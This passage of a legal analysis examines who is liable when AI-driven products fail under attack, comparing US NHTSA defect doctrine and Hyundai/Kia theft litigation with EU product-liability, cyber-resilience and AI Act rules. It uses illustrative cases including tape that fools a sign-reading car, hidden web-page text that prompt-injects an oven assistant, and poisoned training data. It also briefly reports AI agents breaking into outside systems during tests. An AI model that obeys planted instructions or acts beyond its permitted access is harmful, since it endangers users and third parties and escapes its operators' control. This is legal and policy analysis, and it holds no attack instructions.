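The change makes the bulletin's best-known sentence harder to interpret. It still says that "vulnerabilities" can be defects, but because the bulletin leaves cybersecurity for later, the word may simply mean weaknesses. The bulletin may or may not cover a sign altered with tape. NHTSA could treat the car's misreading of the sign as an ordinary failure of an automated system, since nobody hacks the car's computer. It could also treat the tape as an attack, in which case the bulletin postpones the question.

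### What NHTSA has published since

Six years later, NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) advised manufacturers to consider the risks of manipulated sensor signals, such as road sign modification, lidar spoofing and false positives in machine learning. It also recommended designing vehicles without unreasonable safety risks, "including those from potential cybersecurity threats and vulnerabilities." A carmaker that has read this guidance can hardly claim it was not warned about altered road signs, which could matter in a negligence case.

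The guidance, however, is voluntary engineering advice. In the notice announcing it, NHTSA counted 70 recommended practices but gave no test for deciding when a security flaw is a defect. The agency also refused to define terms such as "end-of-life," because a definition might wrongly suggest a limit on the manufacturer's duty to report safety defects. It expected that society might tolerate much less cybersecurity risk in self-driving vehicles than in traditional ones, and said it would consider this in future updates.

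As of late 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have issued the promised interpretation or revived the five factors. Its practice offers little guidance. According to Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Provides Cybersecurity Best Practices for Automotive Industry* (2022), the agency described the 2015 recall of about 1.4 million vehicles, after a Jeep was hacked remotely, as the first and only one related to cybersecurity. In 2023 it declined to seek a recall of Hyundai and Kia cars that were easy to steal.

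NHTSA still uses the old cases. Its *Initial Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators* (2026) relies on *Wheels* for the rule that the agency need not identify a root cause, and on *Pitman Arms* for the rule that failure of a vital component is an unreasonable risk. The page it cites for the second rule is again from Judge Leventhal's partial dissent. The inflators, made in China and probably imported illegally, had exploded in twelve crashes and killed ten people. NHTSA made the decision final on April 29. A note from the law firm Sidley, *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades* (2026), describes how rare such an order is.

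Twelve inflators had exploded, so the case did not test whether a known cause is enough without a record of failures. Manufacturers also usually recall vehicles without a final order, so judges seldom examine NHTSA's theories. If a carmaker refused to recall the sign reader, the bulletin would not bind the court. The judges in *Wheels* described an enforcement case as a fresh trial in which the government has to prove the safety defect.

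### From careless owners to attackers

Nobody in the three GM cases was trying to make the vehicle fail. The wheels cracked under heavy loads, the plugs worked loose as the metal expanded with heat, and the steering arms broke from fatigue. To apply these cases to the tape, NHTSA has to treat an attack as something that happens in normal operation.

A footnote in *Wheels* makes this view harder to defend. The judges wrote that it was possible, "and perhaps probable," that a handful of the more than 300,000 trucks would carry enough to weigh 12,000 pounds. They still did not consider such a load foreseeable, because they used the word to mean within the expected range of actual use. A carmaker would say that so few people put tape on speed signs that this, too, falls outside the expected range.

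The comparison is weaker than it looks, because overloading a truck affects only that truck, while a taped sign affects every car of the line that passes it. Suppose that people tape only 20 signs a year and that 50 such cars pass each sign before someone removes the tape. At the invented risk of one injury in 185 passes, those 1,000 passes would be expected to cause about five injuries a year, more than GM's expert predicted for the rest of the carburetors' life. The number of taped signs is a guess, though, and if nobody tapes a sign, the expected number of injuries is zero. Heat will loosen a certain share of plugs whatever anyone decides, but an attack depends on someone choosing to carry it out, and past failures are little help in predicting how many people will.

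It is also unclear from the three GM cases whose conduct counts as abuse. The defense that the court recognized in *Wheels* concerns owners who misuse or neglect their vehicles, and a driver who passes a taped sign has done neither. A judge could conclude that the defense doesn't cover sabotage by strangers, which would help NHTSA. But a judge could also reason that if gross abuse by an owner falls outside normal operation, sabotage by a stranger surely does.

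In its draft bulletin, NHTSA wrote that failures must be attributable to the vehicle itself, "rather than the driver or the road conditions," and cited the D.C. Circuit's decision in *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988). A carmaker could quote that sentence in its defense, since a taped sign is arguably a road condition. The final text omits the sentence, but the omission doesn't change the case it cited. The court in that case also stressed that the record in the earlier *Wheels* and *Pitman Arms* cases "abounded with broken wheels and failed pitman arms." There is no such record for a sign reader that has failed only on a test track.

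Still, "attributable to the vehicle" can't mean that nothing else contributed, or the overloaded wheels could never have been defective. In the final bulletin, NHTSA gives the example of an electronic gearshift that doesn't let drivers feel which gear they are in, so a driver may get out wrongly believing that the car is in park. Although the driver made the mistake, the design may be an unreasonable risk if it neither warns the driver effectively nor holds the car still. NHTSA says the same of a partly automated car that relies on an inattentive driver to take over. These examples establish that makers must plan for predictable human error, but they don't settle whether makers must also plan for malice.

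NHTSA may do best to leave the attacker out of its case. It could argue that signs ordinarily pick up stickers, scratches and dirt, that people read them anyway, and that a car that misreads such a sign and accelerates to 80 lacks the margin of safety required by *Wheels*. The tape would then be evidence of a general weakness, much as a heavy test load shows that a wheel is too thin. This case is strong if common damage to signs also causes misreadings. But models can handle random disturbances well and still fail against deliberate ones. If only a carefully designed strip of tape causes the misreading, NHTSA would again have to predict what attackers will do.

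### When software itself is a product

The car is plainly a product, so the sign-reader case does not require deciding whether software alone is one. That question matters when the injured person sues a separate software company, such as the supplier of the sign-reading model or the maker of an app that controls an oven. American product liability developed around physical goods. The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, but it also includes other things when people distribute and use them similarly enough to tangible property.

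The best-known recent ruling on an AI application came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in a federal trial court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling never reached an appeals court, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

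The distinction should be easier to apply to machines that act physically. A chatbot's words may be both the harm and a form of expression, but a command to an oven is hard to describe as an idea. A person injured in the kitchen fire could point to the app's design, which let text on a web page turn on the oven.

Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify them as products and create a federal right to sue over harm from defective ones. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse if this Congress does not pass it before its term ends on January 3, 2027. If it became law, people injured by a model that fails only under attack would still have to prove that the model was defective, but they could sue the software company without first arguing about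 whether code is a product.

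## How European Union law makes security part of product safety

American courts are still deciding whether software is a product, but the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, counts it as one and imposes strict liability on manufacturers. The directive also deals with attackers, whom the judges in the three GM cases never had to consider.

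Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the national laws that put the directive into effect. The new rules cover products that first reach the market on or after that day. The original text said "after 9 December," while the 1985 directive that it replaces continued to apply only to products sold before that date, so neither directive would have covered a car first sold on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this by changing the wording to "after 8 December."

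Cars already on the road stay under the 1985 directive, which leaves it uncertain whether software is a product. But if an update substantially modifies a product, for example by adding an unplanned function that creates a new hazard, the new directive treats the product as newly supplied at that moment. The new rules could therefore apply to an older car if its maker adds sign reading by download.

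### What counts as a product and as a defect

Software is a product whether the customer gets it on a device, through the cloud or by subscription. A recital to the directive lists AI systems among its examples of software. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. They guide judges but don't bind them as the articles do.) Information is not a product, so in the kitchen example the directive covers the assistant that controls the oven but not the web page with the hidden instruction. The page's author may be liable under other laws, but not as a manufacturer.

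Under the directive, people, but not companies, can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Property used only for professional purposes is excluded. The worker hit by the robot arm could claim for a broken wrist, but the factory could not claim for a smashed conveyor belt. Privacy violations and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves, so physical harm matters here much as it does in the United States.

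A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person has a right to expect, or the safety that EU or national law requires. The expectations are those of the public at large, so it doesn't matter that some drivers know how easily tape fools a camera. Judges must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its reasonably foreseeable use and any recall. They must also consider the safety requirements that apply to it, "including safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements." According to a recital, a court can find a product defective because of a cybersecurity vulnerability, for example if the product fails to meet such requirements.

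A vulnerability counts as a defect only if it makes the product less safe than the public has a right to expect, so a flaw that affects only the car's trip log would not be enough. Courts will have to decide how much resistance to attack the public has a right to expect from a car, and none has yet ruled on this under the new directive.

A warning in the manual about altered signs would not excuse the surge to 80, because under the directive warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A court may also find a product defective without examining that unit if another unit from the same series has already proved defective. That rule would fit the sign reader well, but the recital describing it ties it to products that raise especially high safety expectations, such as life-sustaining medical devices, and it is uncertain whether a court would extend it to cars.

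Judges must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. Suppose the kitchen assistant learns from the requests it receives, and a malicious guest keeps asking it to heat the oven at midnight until it does so unprompted. Its maker could not escape liability by showing that the assistant worked properly when it was sold. The sign reader is a simpler case because it doesn't learn after release and misreads the tape from the first day.

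### Missing updates and other people's acts

Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market. The directive removes this defense if the defect lies in software that the manufacturer controls, or in a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, itself or through another company. A connected car may therefore stay under its maker's control for most of its life.

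The directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, as a recital expressly states. It makes the manufacturer liable only if a missing update leaves a product defective and someone is injured as a result. The duty to supply updates comes from other laws. Under the EU's 2019 directive on the sale of goods, a seller must make sure that consumers receive the updates, including security updates, that keep a product with digital elements as the contract requires. This duty lasts as long as a consumer can reasonably expect, or longer if the contract provides for continuous updates. The seller usually can't write the update and depends on the manufacturer for it. The Cyber Resilience Act will place a duty on manufacturers themselves from December 2027, though not for cars.

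If an owner ignores an update, the manufacturer is not liable for its absence, because installation was beyond the manufacturer's control. The cyclist might still win, because the tape would have fooled the model on the day of sale. The defect was arguably in the car from the beginning, in which case the manufacturer cannot defend itself by claiming that it arose later. Compensation can also be reduced if the injured person was negligent, for example by failing to install an update. That could count against an injured driver, but not against the cyclist, who had nothing to install.

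Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if that act and a defect together cause the damage. The matching recital gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The cyclist can therefore claim the full amount from the carmaker even if the police catch the person who applied the tape. The carmaker may try to recover the money from that person under national law, but it bears the risk that the person cannot pay or is never identified.

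Article 13 applies only if the product is defective, so a carmaker would mainly argue that its car was not defective. It would say that a car that reads every ordinary sign correctly is as safe as the public can expect, and that the tape alone caused the crash. If the court agreed, the rule on third parties would not help the cyclist.

### The altered sign under the directive

Suppose the car first reached the market in January 2027 and hits the cyclist in Budapest that summer. The cyclist must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. For the defect and the causal link, the directive provides several presumptions:

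| What the cyclist must prove | When the court presumes it | The altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Never | Medical records show the injury |
| Defect | The carmaker fails to disclose relevant evidence | Depends on the carmaker's conduct |
| Defect | The car breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | Difficult if the car meets the vehicle approval rules |
| Defect | An obvious malfunction caused the harm in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Arguable |
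| Causal link | The car is defective and the harm is typical of the defect | Likely, once the court accepts the defect |
| Defect, causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, and what the cyclist must prove is likely | Promising |

The cyclist would probably begin by requesting evidence. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can have the court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results or the car's camera pictures. The court can also require the manufacturer to compile new documents and to present technical material in an understandable form, though it must protect trade secrets. Claimants in some member states could previously obtain much less.

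The quickest way to establish a defect would be to show an obvious malfunction. The directive gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes, and a judge may find the malfunction just as obvious when a car speeds up to 80 past a 30 sign. The carmaker would answer that a sign altered with tape is not an ordinary circumstance. It could also cite a recital under which foreseeable use includes use that results from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour," and argue that taping a road sign is not lawful. But that passage concerns how people use the product. The driver used the car lawfully and as intended, and the person who taped the sign never used it.

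The presumption for excessively difficult cases fits the sign reader better. The directive lists machine learning among the kinds of complexity that can make proof too difficult, and claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works or why it makes their case harder. The cyclist would only have to show that a defect is likely. A track test in which the same tape makes the same model read 80 should be strong evidence of that.

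The carmaker can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with records showing that the driver pressed the accelerator. The presumptions can spare the cyclist from explaining what happened inside the model, but the court must still decide what safety people may expect on roads where someone might tamper with a sign. The carmaker may also have a defense if the state of knowledge made the defect impossible to discover.

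The cyclist has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the car reached the market, and ordinary updates do not extend that period. Many cars stay on the road longer than that, so someone injured by an old car with an outdated sign reader could have no claim under the directive.

### When the model comes from a supplier

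If the carmaker bought the sign-reading model from another company, the cyclist can claim from either company or both. Under the directive, the carmaker is liable for the car, including any defective component it chose to build in. The supplier is liable if its component was defective and made the car defective. Each can owe the full amount, and the companies then settle between themselves who pays. The cyclist therefore doesn't have to find out which company made the mistake before suing the carmaker.

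Unlike the carmaker, the supplier can defend itself by proving that the defect comes from the design of the car or from the carmaker's instructions. This defense should succeed if the supplier sold the model for a trip log and the carmaker connected it to the speed control. It is weaker if the supplier advertised the model for speed control and knew that the car would have no cross-check.

A carmaker may also agree by contract not to recover its losses from a small software supplier, but the agreement cannot reduce what either company owes the cyclist. If the supplier is outside the EU, the company that imports the component may be liable as well.

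The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business, so a volunteer who publishes a sign-reading model is not liable to the cyclist under it. A carmaker that builds the model into its cars is liable for the model's defects and cannot share the compensation with the volunteer. Much the same probably applies to poisoned training data. If the robot maker trained its model on a public collection of pictures, the pictures seem closer to information than to a product, and the injured worker would have to claim from the robot maker.

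### Which countries are ready

The cyclist's claim against the carmaker comes from national law, not the directive, and many member states are late in writing the directive into their law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm survey, found in late summer 2026 that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

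The Bundestag, the lower house of Germany's parliament, has since passed the German law, in the week of its scheduled vote on 8 October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules will cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, and Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that by 4 December the government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

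If a member state is late in adopting the directive, injured people face a problem, because under EU law individuals cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. A cyclist hit by a car in Vienna might have to rely on the existing Austrian statute, which judges would interpret in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. The cyclist might also be able to sue the state for missing the deadline, but that would be slower than a claim against the carmaker.

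Even states that meet the deadline may end up with somewhat different rules. Member states generally cannot make the rules stricter or more lenient, but Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have drafted the "excessive difficulties" condition in less demanding language. If those drafts become law and survive a challenge, a claimant might obtain the presumption more easily in Sweden than in Germany.

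### Laws that apply before anyone is hurt

The Product Liability Directive applies only after an injury. Four EU regulations, which apply in every member state without national legislation, set requirements for products before anyone is hurt. They also affect liability, because a product that doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement is presumed defective if the requirement was meant to prevent the harm that occurred. This presumption is the main way a European security rule can become part of the definition of a safety defect.

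The General Product Safety Regulation has applied since 13 December 2024. It allows only safe consumer products on the market and covers risks that more specific EU laws do not. The factors for judging safety include a product's learning and predictive functions. They also include, where the nature of the product requires them, the cybersecurity features needed to protect it against outside influences, including malicious third parties, that could affect its safety. For the kitchen assistant, hidden text on a recipe page is plainly an influence from a malicious third party, and an oven left on overnight is a safety problem. It is less clear which "features" the maker would need. A limit on how long the assistant can run the oven would surely count, but there may be no feature that reliably stops a language model from following planted instructions.

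If a product turns out to be dangerous, its manufacturer must correct it, warn consumers and inform the authorities, and may have to recall it. These duties apply even if no attack has taken place, although the probability of an attack affects how serious the risk is.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a device or network. Its reporting duties for manufacturers took effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. Manufacturers must report a vulnerability if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in someone's system without permission. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. They must also report severe security incidents. The assistant's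 maker must therefore report a vulnerability that a criminal's recipe page has been using to turn on ovens, but not one that a researcher has only demonstrated on her own oven.

The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Products must then have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market, and manufacturers must supply security updates, generally for free, during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. One recital mentions adversarial attacks and data poisoning as risks that makers of high-risk AI systems should assess, so the Act is not limited to conventional hacking.

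Many of the Act's requirements have nothing to do with injury. An oven that leaks its owner's recipes may violate the Act, but that violation would not support a claim by someone burned in a kitchen fire. The connection to injury is much closer if the maker never supplied an update that would have kept strangers from turning on the oven. A court would have to decide in each case whether the requirement was relevant to safety.

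Article 15 of the AI Act covers attacks on learned models most explicitly. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and adversarial examples. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if that product must be assessed by an outside body. A model that sets the dose in an insulin pump would be a typical case.

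The words "where appropriate" leave much unspecified. Article 15 does not set a level of accuracy that a model must keep under attack, and it could hardly demand complete resistance, because no known method provides it. A claimant would find it much easier to prove a violation if the maker had taken no measures than if its measures had failed.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers products such as the factory robot arm. It requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. Resistance to attack is therefore part of the safety requirement itself, while NHTSA has no statute that mentions sabotage in this way. It remains unclear which attacks a robot maker should foresee.

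The regulation also requires protection against accidental or intentional corruption of software and data that are critical for safety. This requirement applies more clearly to an intruder changing the arm's software than to the orange badge attack, in which the attacker corrupted the training data before the arm existed. The requirement for control systems is broader and seems the better basis for the injured worker's claim.

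Legislators have postponed part of this timetable. The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, and a year later to AI in regulated products. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* (2026) reported that Parliament and the member states agreed on later dates while still arguing about the rest of the reform. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records that Parliament approved the package in June. The package has since entered into force.

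| Law | Applies from |
|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | 13 December 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | 11 September 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Products first supplied from 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems in listed areas | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | 11 December 2027 |
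| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The delay also affects liability, because until August 2028 a patient injured by the insulin pump cannot use a violation of Article 15 to obtain a presumption of defect. The patient can still argue that the pump was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and may be able to rely on the security requirements in the medical device rules.

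### Why cars follow their own rules

Most of these requirements do not apply directly to the car with the sign reader. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle safety regulation, and the Machinery Regulation generally excludes road vehicles. Article 15 of the AI Act does not bind the carmaker on its own either. Instead, the Act amends the vehicle regulations so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules for AI safety components in vehicles.

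A carmaker must get approval for every type of vehicle before sale, which includes checks under UN rules on vehicle cybersecurity. The maker remains responsible after approval, because the authorities can require it to correct or recall a vehicle that later turns out to present a serious risk.

Approval does not prevent a liability claim either. The directive excuses a manufacturer only if the defect is due to compliance with legal requirements. Since July 2024, new cars in the EU have had to carry a speed assistant that informs the driver of the limit, and many such systems read signs with a camera. The excuse should fail even if the carmaker argues that the law made it install the sign reader, because the law does not require a car to accelerate to 80 on the basis of one camera reading. Approval would still help the carmaker, because without a violation of the vehicle rules, the cyclist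 cannot use the presumption that applies when a product breaks a safety requirement and has to rely on one of the other presumptions.

### The dispute over separate AI liability rules

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have lowered the burden of proof for claimants, let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presumed that the provider's fault caused the harm.

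The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI liability directive. In May, Parliament's internal market committee rejected the proposal by 32 votes to 15, as Agence Europe reported in *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*. The Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025. In December, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

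The argument resumed in autumn 2026, after AI agents broke into outside systems during tests. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen repeatedly said at a Dublin summit in October that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. A week later, members of the European Parliament debated the matter in Strasbourg. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake," according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that AI companies should be liable as other manufacturers are. She wants a new act that also covers AI testing and development.

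Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports the views of Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act. Benifei said that fines under the act punish companies but do not compensate victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation when AI systems make autonomous decisions.

Speaking for the Commission, Jozef Síkela told Parliament that the Commission had supported the directive but that national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, objected to more regulation in principle. She argued that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Axel Voss, a German conservative,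 proposed an international inspection regime with liability requirements, so the division was not strictly between left and right.

From 9 December, a company that sells defective AI software will be liable for injuries without proof of fault, just like the maker of a defective phone charger. This makes the charger comparison a weaker argument for a new law. The cyclist would also gain little from the withdrawn proposal, because it would have made fault-based claims easier and the cyclist does not need to prove fault to claim against the carmaker.

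Síkela's answer is also incomplete, because the Product Liability Directive covers only some kinds of harm and some defendants. If an agent escapes from a test and damages another company's systems, the directive gives no claim, because the victim is a company and the agent may never have been on the market. The directive also does not cover claims against those who merely operate an AI product. If false laser echoes stop the shuttle bus and a passenger falls, the passenger can claim under the directive against the bus's manufacturer. But a claim that the transport company was careless to keep running the bus after earlier attacks would depend on national law, and easier proof of fault could help the passenger there.

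## The view that the attacker is responsible, not the product

American business groups argue that a company should usually owe nothing for a stranger's crime, even a foreseeable one. By this reasoning, the person who taped the sign is responsible and the carmaker is not, because the car reads ordinary signs correctly and almost any product can be made dangerous deliberately. Carmakers have taken a similar position on hacking. Fiat Chrysler, for example, recalled its remotely hackable Jeeps but denied that they had a defect. The EU's new directive, in contrast, requires the maker of a defective car to compensate an injured cyclist in full even if a criminal's act contributed to the crash.

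No American appeals court appears to have ruled on a crash at an altered road sign. The most similar large group of cases concerns Hyundai and Kia cars that teenagers could steal with a USB plug.

### The argument that companies owe no duty

One of the fullest statements of the view is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Motion for Leave to File Brief for Amici Curiae* (2026). The Chamber, a national business federation, filed it with a state business group in New York's highest court. Five New York municipalities had sued Hyundai and Kia for negligence to recover what they had spent dealing with stolen cars.

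A negligence claim requires that the defendant owed this particular plaintiff a legal duty of care. Judges decide whether a duty exists, often before a jury hears any evidence. In New York, people and companies generally have no duty to control a stranger's conduct in order to protect others. The exception is a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer, such as between parent and child or between a bus company and its passengers. Both sides agreed that Hyundai and Kia had no such relationship with the thieves or the cities, and the Chamber considered that enough to end the case.

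The Chamber relies heavily on two earlier New York decisions. In *Waters*, a criminal forced a passerby into an apartment building with broken locks and assaulted her. Repairing the locks could have prevented the assault. The court held that the landlord owed her no duty, because the landlord had no control over the criminal and a duty to her would have been a duty to the public at large. In *Hamilton*, relatives of people killed with handguns sued the manufacturers over how they marketed and distributed guns. The court again found no duty, because there were potentially thousands of plaintiffs and the connection between the manufacturers and the shootings was remote.

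The cities answered that Hyundai and Kia should have designed the cars carefully while the cars were still in their possession, and that this didn't require anyone to control thieves. The Chamber replied that the landlord in *Waters* could also have fixed the lock before the criminal arrived. In its view, "control" means power over the criminal, and the ability to prevent the harm is not enough.

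The Manhattan Institute (2026), a think tank that favors free markets, filed a brief on the same side about foreseeability. The institute accepts that people should not be liable for harm they could not have anticipated, but it argues that foreseeability can only limit an existing duty, not create one. Otherwise, it says, a company would owe a duty to everyone its carelessness might foreseeably injure, however remote the connection. The institute concedes that this caution may leave some people without compensation that traditional tort principles would have given them.

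Both briefs warn of limitless liability. The Chamber says that companies would become "quasi-insurers" against crime. It argues that if carmakers must prevent theft, the same reasoning could apply to phone makers, or to shops whose customers might be robbed on the way home. Carmakers might also have to guard against customers who drive drunk or use their own cars in robberies. Companies could not predict what a jury would later decide they should have done, so they would raise prices, copy their competitors' designs to be safe, or withdraw useful products.

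This warning is less convincing for drunk driving than for car theft. When a drunk driver hits someone, the car does what its maker designed it to do, so the victim has no defect to point to. A rule that makes companies pay only for defective designs would exclude that case but not the sign reader. On theft, the Chamber notes that plaintiffs have sued even carmakers that installed immobilizers, arguing that they should have done more to prevent it. This worry is more serious for learned models because no known method stops every adversarial example, so an injured person could always name some attack that the maker failed to prevent.

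The Chamber also says that it would be unfair to make companies pay for what criminals did, and that victims can pursue the criminals. Being able to do so is little help to a cyclist if nobody finds out who taped the sign, or if the culprit is a teenager with no money. But the carmaker could reply that this is true of most crimes, and that the law doesn't usually make a richer party liable just because the guilty one can't pay.

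Finally, the Chamber would leave anti-theft technology to regulators. In 1968 federal regulators declined to require any specific device because they thought a requirement would discourage innovation. The Chamber adds that New York City, one of the plaintiffs, once made a similar argument when a woman sued it because the police had failed to protect her from an assault. The city argued that judges should not create such responsibilities, and the court agreed. The argument for deferring to regulators is weaker for the sign reader, since no federal standard governs how a car should respond to altered signs. A court might wait years for one while the cars stayed on the road.

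### How the thefts worked

An immobilizer is an electronic lock that keeps the engine from starting without the correct key. According to the allegations in the Ninth Circuit's *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor Am. Inc.* (2025), immobilizers had become standard among global carmakers by the 1990s. Hyundai and Kia put them in some of their more expensive cars but left them out of 25 models made between 2011 and 2022.

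In late 2020, teenagers calling themselves the "Kia Boyz" began posting videos that showed how to steal Kia and Hyundai cars. A thief broke a window, pulled off the plastic cover under the steering column and turned the exposed ignition switch with a USB plug, often in less than a minute. The Sixth Circuit (2025) case record describes an ignition assembly that broke apart with minimal force, so people with little technical skill could steal the cars. Thefts of the two brands in Milwaukee rose nearly eightfold between 2020 and 2021.

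The thefts soon endangered people as well as property. Young thieves filmed themselves speeding through school zones and crowds, and some hit pedestrians. By February 2023, NHTSA had linked the videos to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths, according to Insurance Journal's *States Urge Hyundai, Kia to Do More to Tackle Theft Risk* (2023). Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, linked thefts of the two brands in Minneapolis alone to five homicides and 265 vehicle accidents in 2022. His accident count for one city is far higher than NHTSA's national crash count, probably because it includes more kinds of incidents.

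The companies offered a free software upgrade for 8.3 million cars and gave out steering wheel locks. Some affected cars could not take the upgrade, and it did not always work. Fortune (2025) describes a man whose car was stolen nine times, seven of them after a software fix.

### Why there was no recall

In April 2023, the attorneys general of 18 states asked NHTSA to order a recall. They argued that the cars did not comply with federal standards and posed an unreasonable risk to public safety, and that the companies had failed to solve the problem, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Mayes Joins States Calling for Recall*. The same models had immobilizers when sold in Canada and Europe, so the companies evidently knew how to install them.

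NHTSA declined to recall the vehicles in June. NBC News' *Feds decline to recall vulnerable Hyundai and Kia vehicles* quotes the reply from Cem Hatipoglu, the agency's acting associate director for enforcement, who wrote that NHTSA had not determined "at this time" that the issue was a safety defect or a violation requiring a recall. He noted that federal rules did not require immobilizers and that the standard "does not contemplate actions taken by criminal actors" who break open the steering column and remove the ignition lock.

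This sentence is the best official support for the view that attackers are responsible, but its scope is uncertain. NBC News and The Asia Business Daily's *'Does Not Meet Recall Criteria' Conclusion* both read it as describing NHTSA's test for recalls in general. If they are right, the agency may disregard criminals whenever it looks for a defect. The details about steering columns and ignition locks suggest a narrower reading, in which Hatipoglu meant only the federal theft-protection standard. That standard requires a starting system that prevents "normal activation" of the engine when the key is out, and breaking the lock is not normal activation. On this reading, he explained why the cars did not violate the standard, but not why they had no defect, which is a separate ground for a recall.

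The number of victims cannot explain the refusal, since a forecast of at most three further injuries was enough in *Carburetors*, and eight people had already died while the thefts continued. More likely, NHTSA did not regard the thieves' conduct as part of the car's normal operation. That reasoning would also count against the cyclist's side. But it fits poorly with NHTSA's 2016 draft bulletin, which called it foreseeable that hackers would exploit vulnerabilities, and with the theft-protection standard, which exists partly to reduce crashes in stolen cars.

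The states later obtained much of what they wanted without a recall. In a settlement that the Wisconsin Department of Justice (2025) announced in December 2025, Hyundai and Kia agreed to put immobilizers in all future cars sold in the United States. They also agreed to offer owners of eligible cars a free zinc-reinforced ignition protector, to pay up to $4.5 million to owners whose cars thieves had damaged, and to give the states another $4.5 million for their costs. The repairs could cost more than $500 million, according to Fortune. The settlement shows that a physical fix was available for cars already on the road, though it doesn't establish that the cars were defective.

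### When a crime breaks the chain of causation

A company that owed a duty and sold a defective product may still escape liability by arguing that the crime was a superseding cause, which is a later act, often a crime, that a court treats as ending the manufacturer's responsibility. The Chamber's argument about duty can end a case before anyone examines what caused the injury. Superseding cause comes up afterward, and a jury usually decides it if reasonable people could disagree.

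The main issue is whether the crime was foreseeable. Under the American Law Institute's older summary of tort law (1965), a crime normally ends the responsibility of someone who merely created an opportunity for it, unless that person should have realized that someone might take the opportunity. The crime also doesn't end their responsibility if its likelihood is what made their conduct careless.

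If a company sells a safe that opens when someone kicks it, the burglar's crime does not excuse the company, because a safe is meant to keep burglars out. A company that sells an ordinary hammer has a much stronger defense if a burglar breaks a window with it, since the hammer has no flaw and nobody expects it to resist burglars.

The ignition lock in a Kia is more like the safe. Its purpose is to stop thieves, so the company that designed it could foresee theft. But for a pedestrian to be injured, the thief must also drive badly, and a court could find that the theft was foreseeable while treating the reckless driving as a separate cause. The cities would answer that teenagers who steal cars for fun are likely to drive them recklessly.

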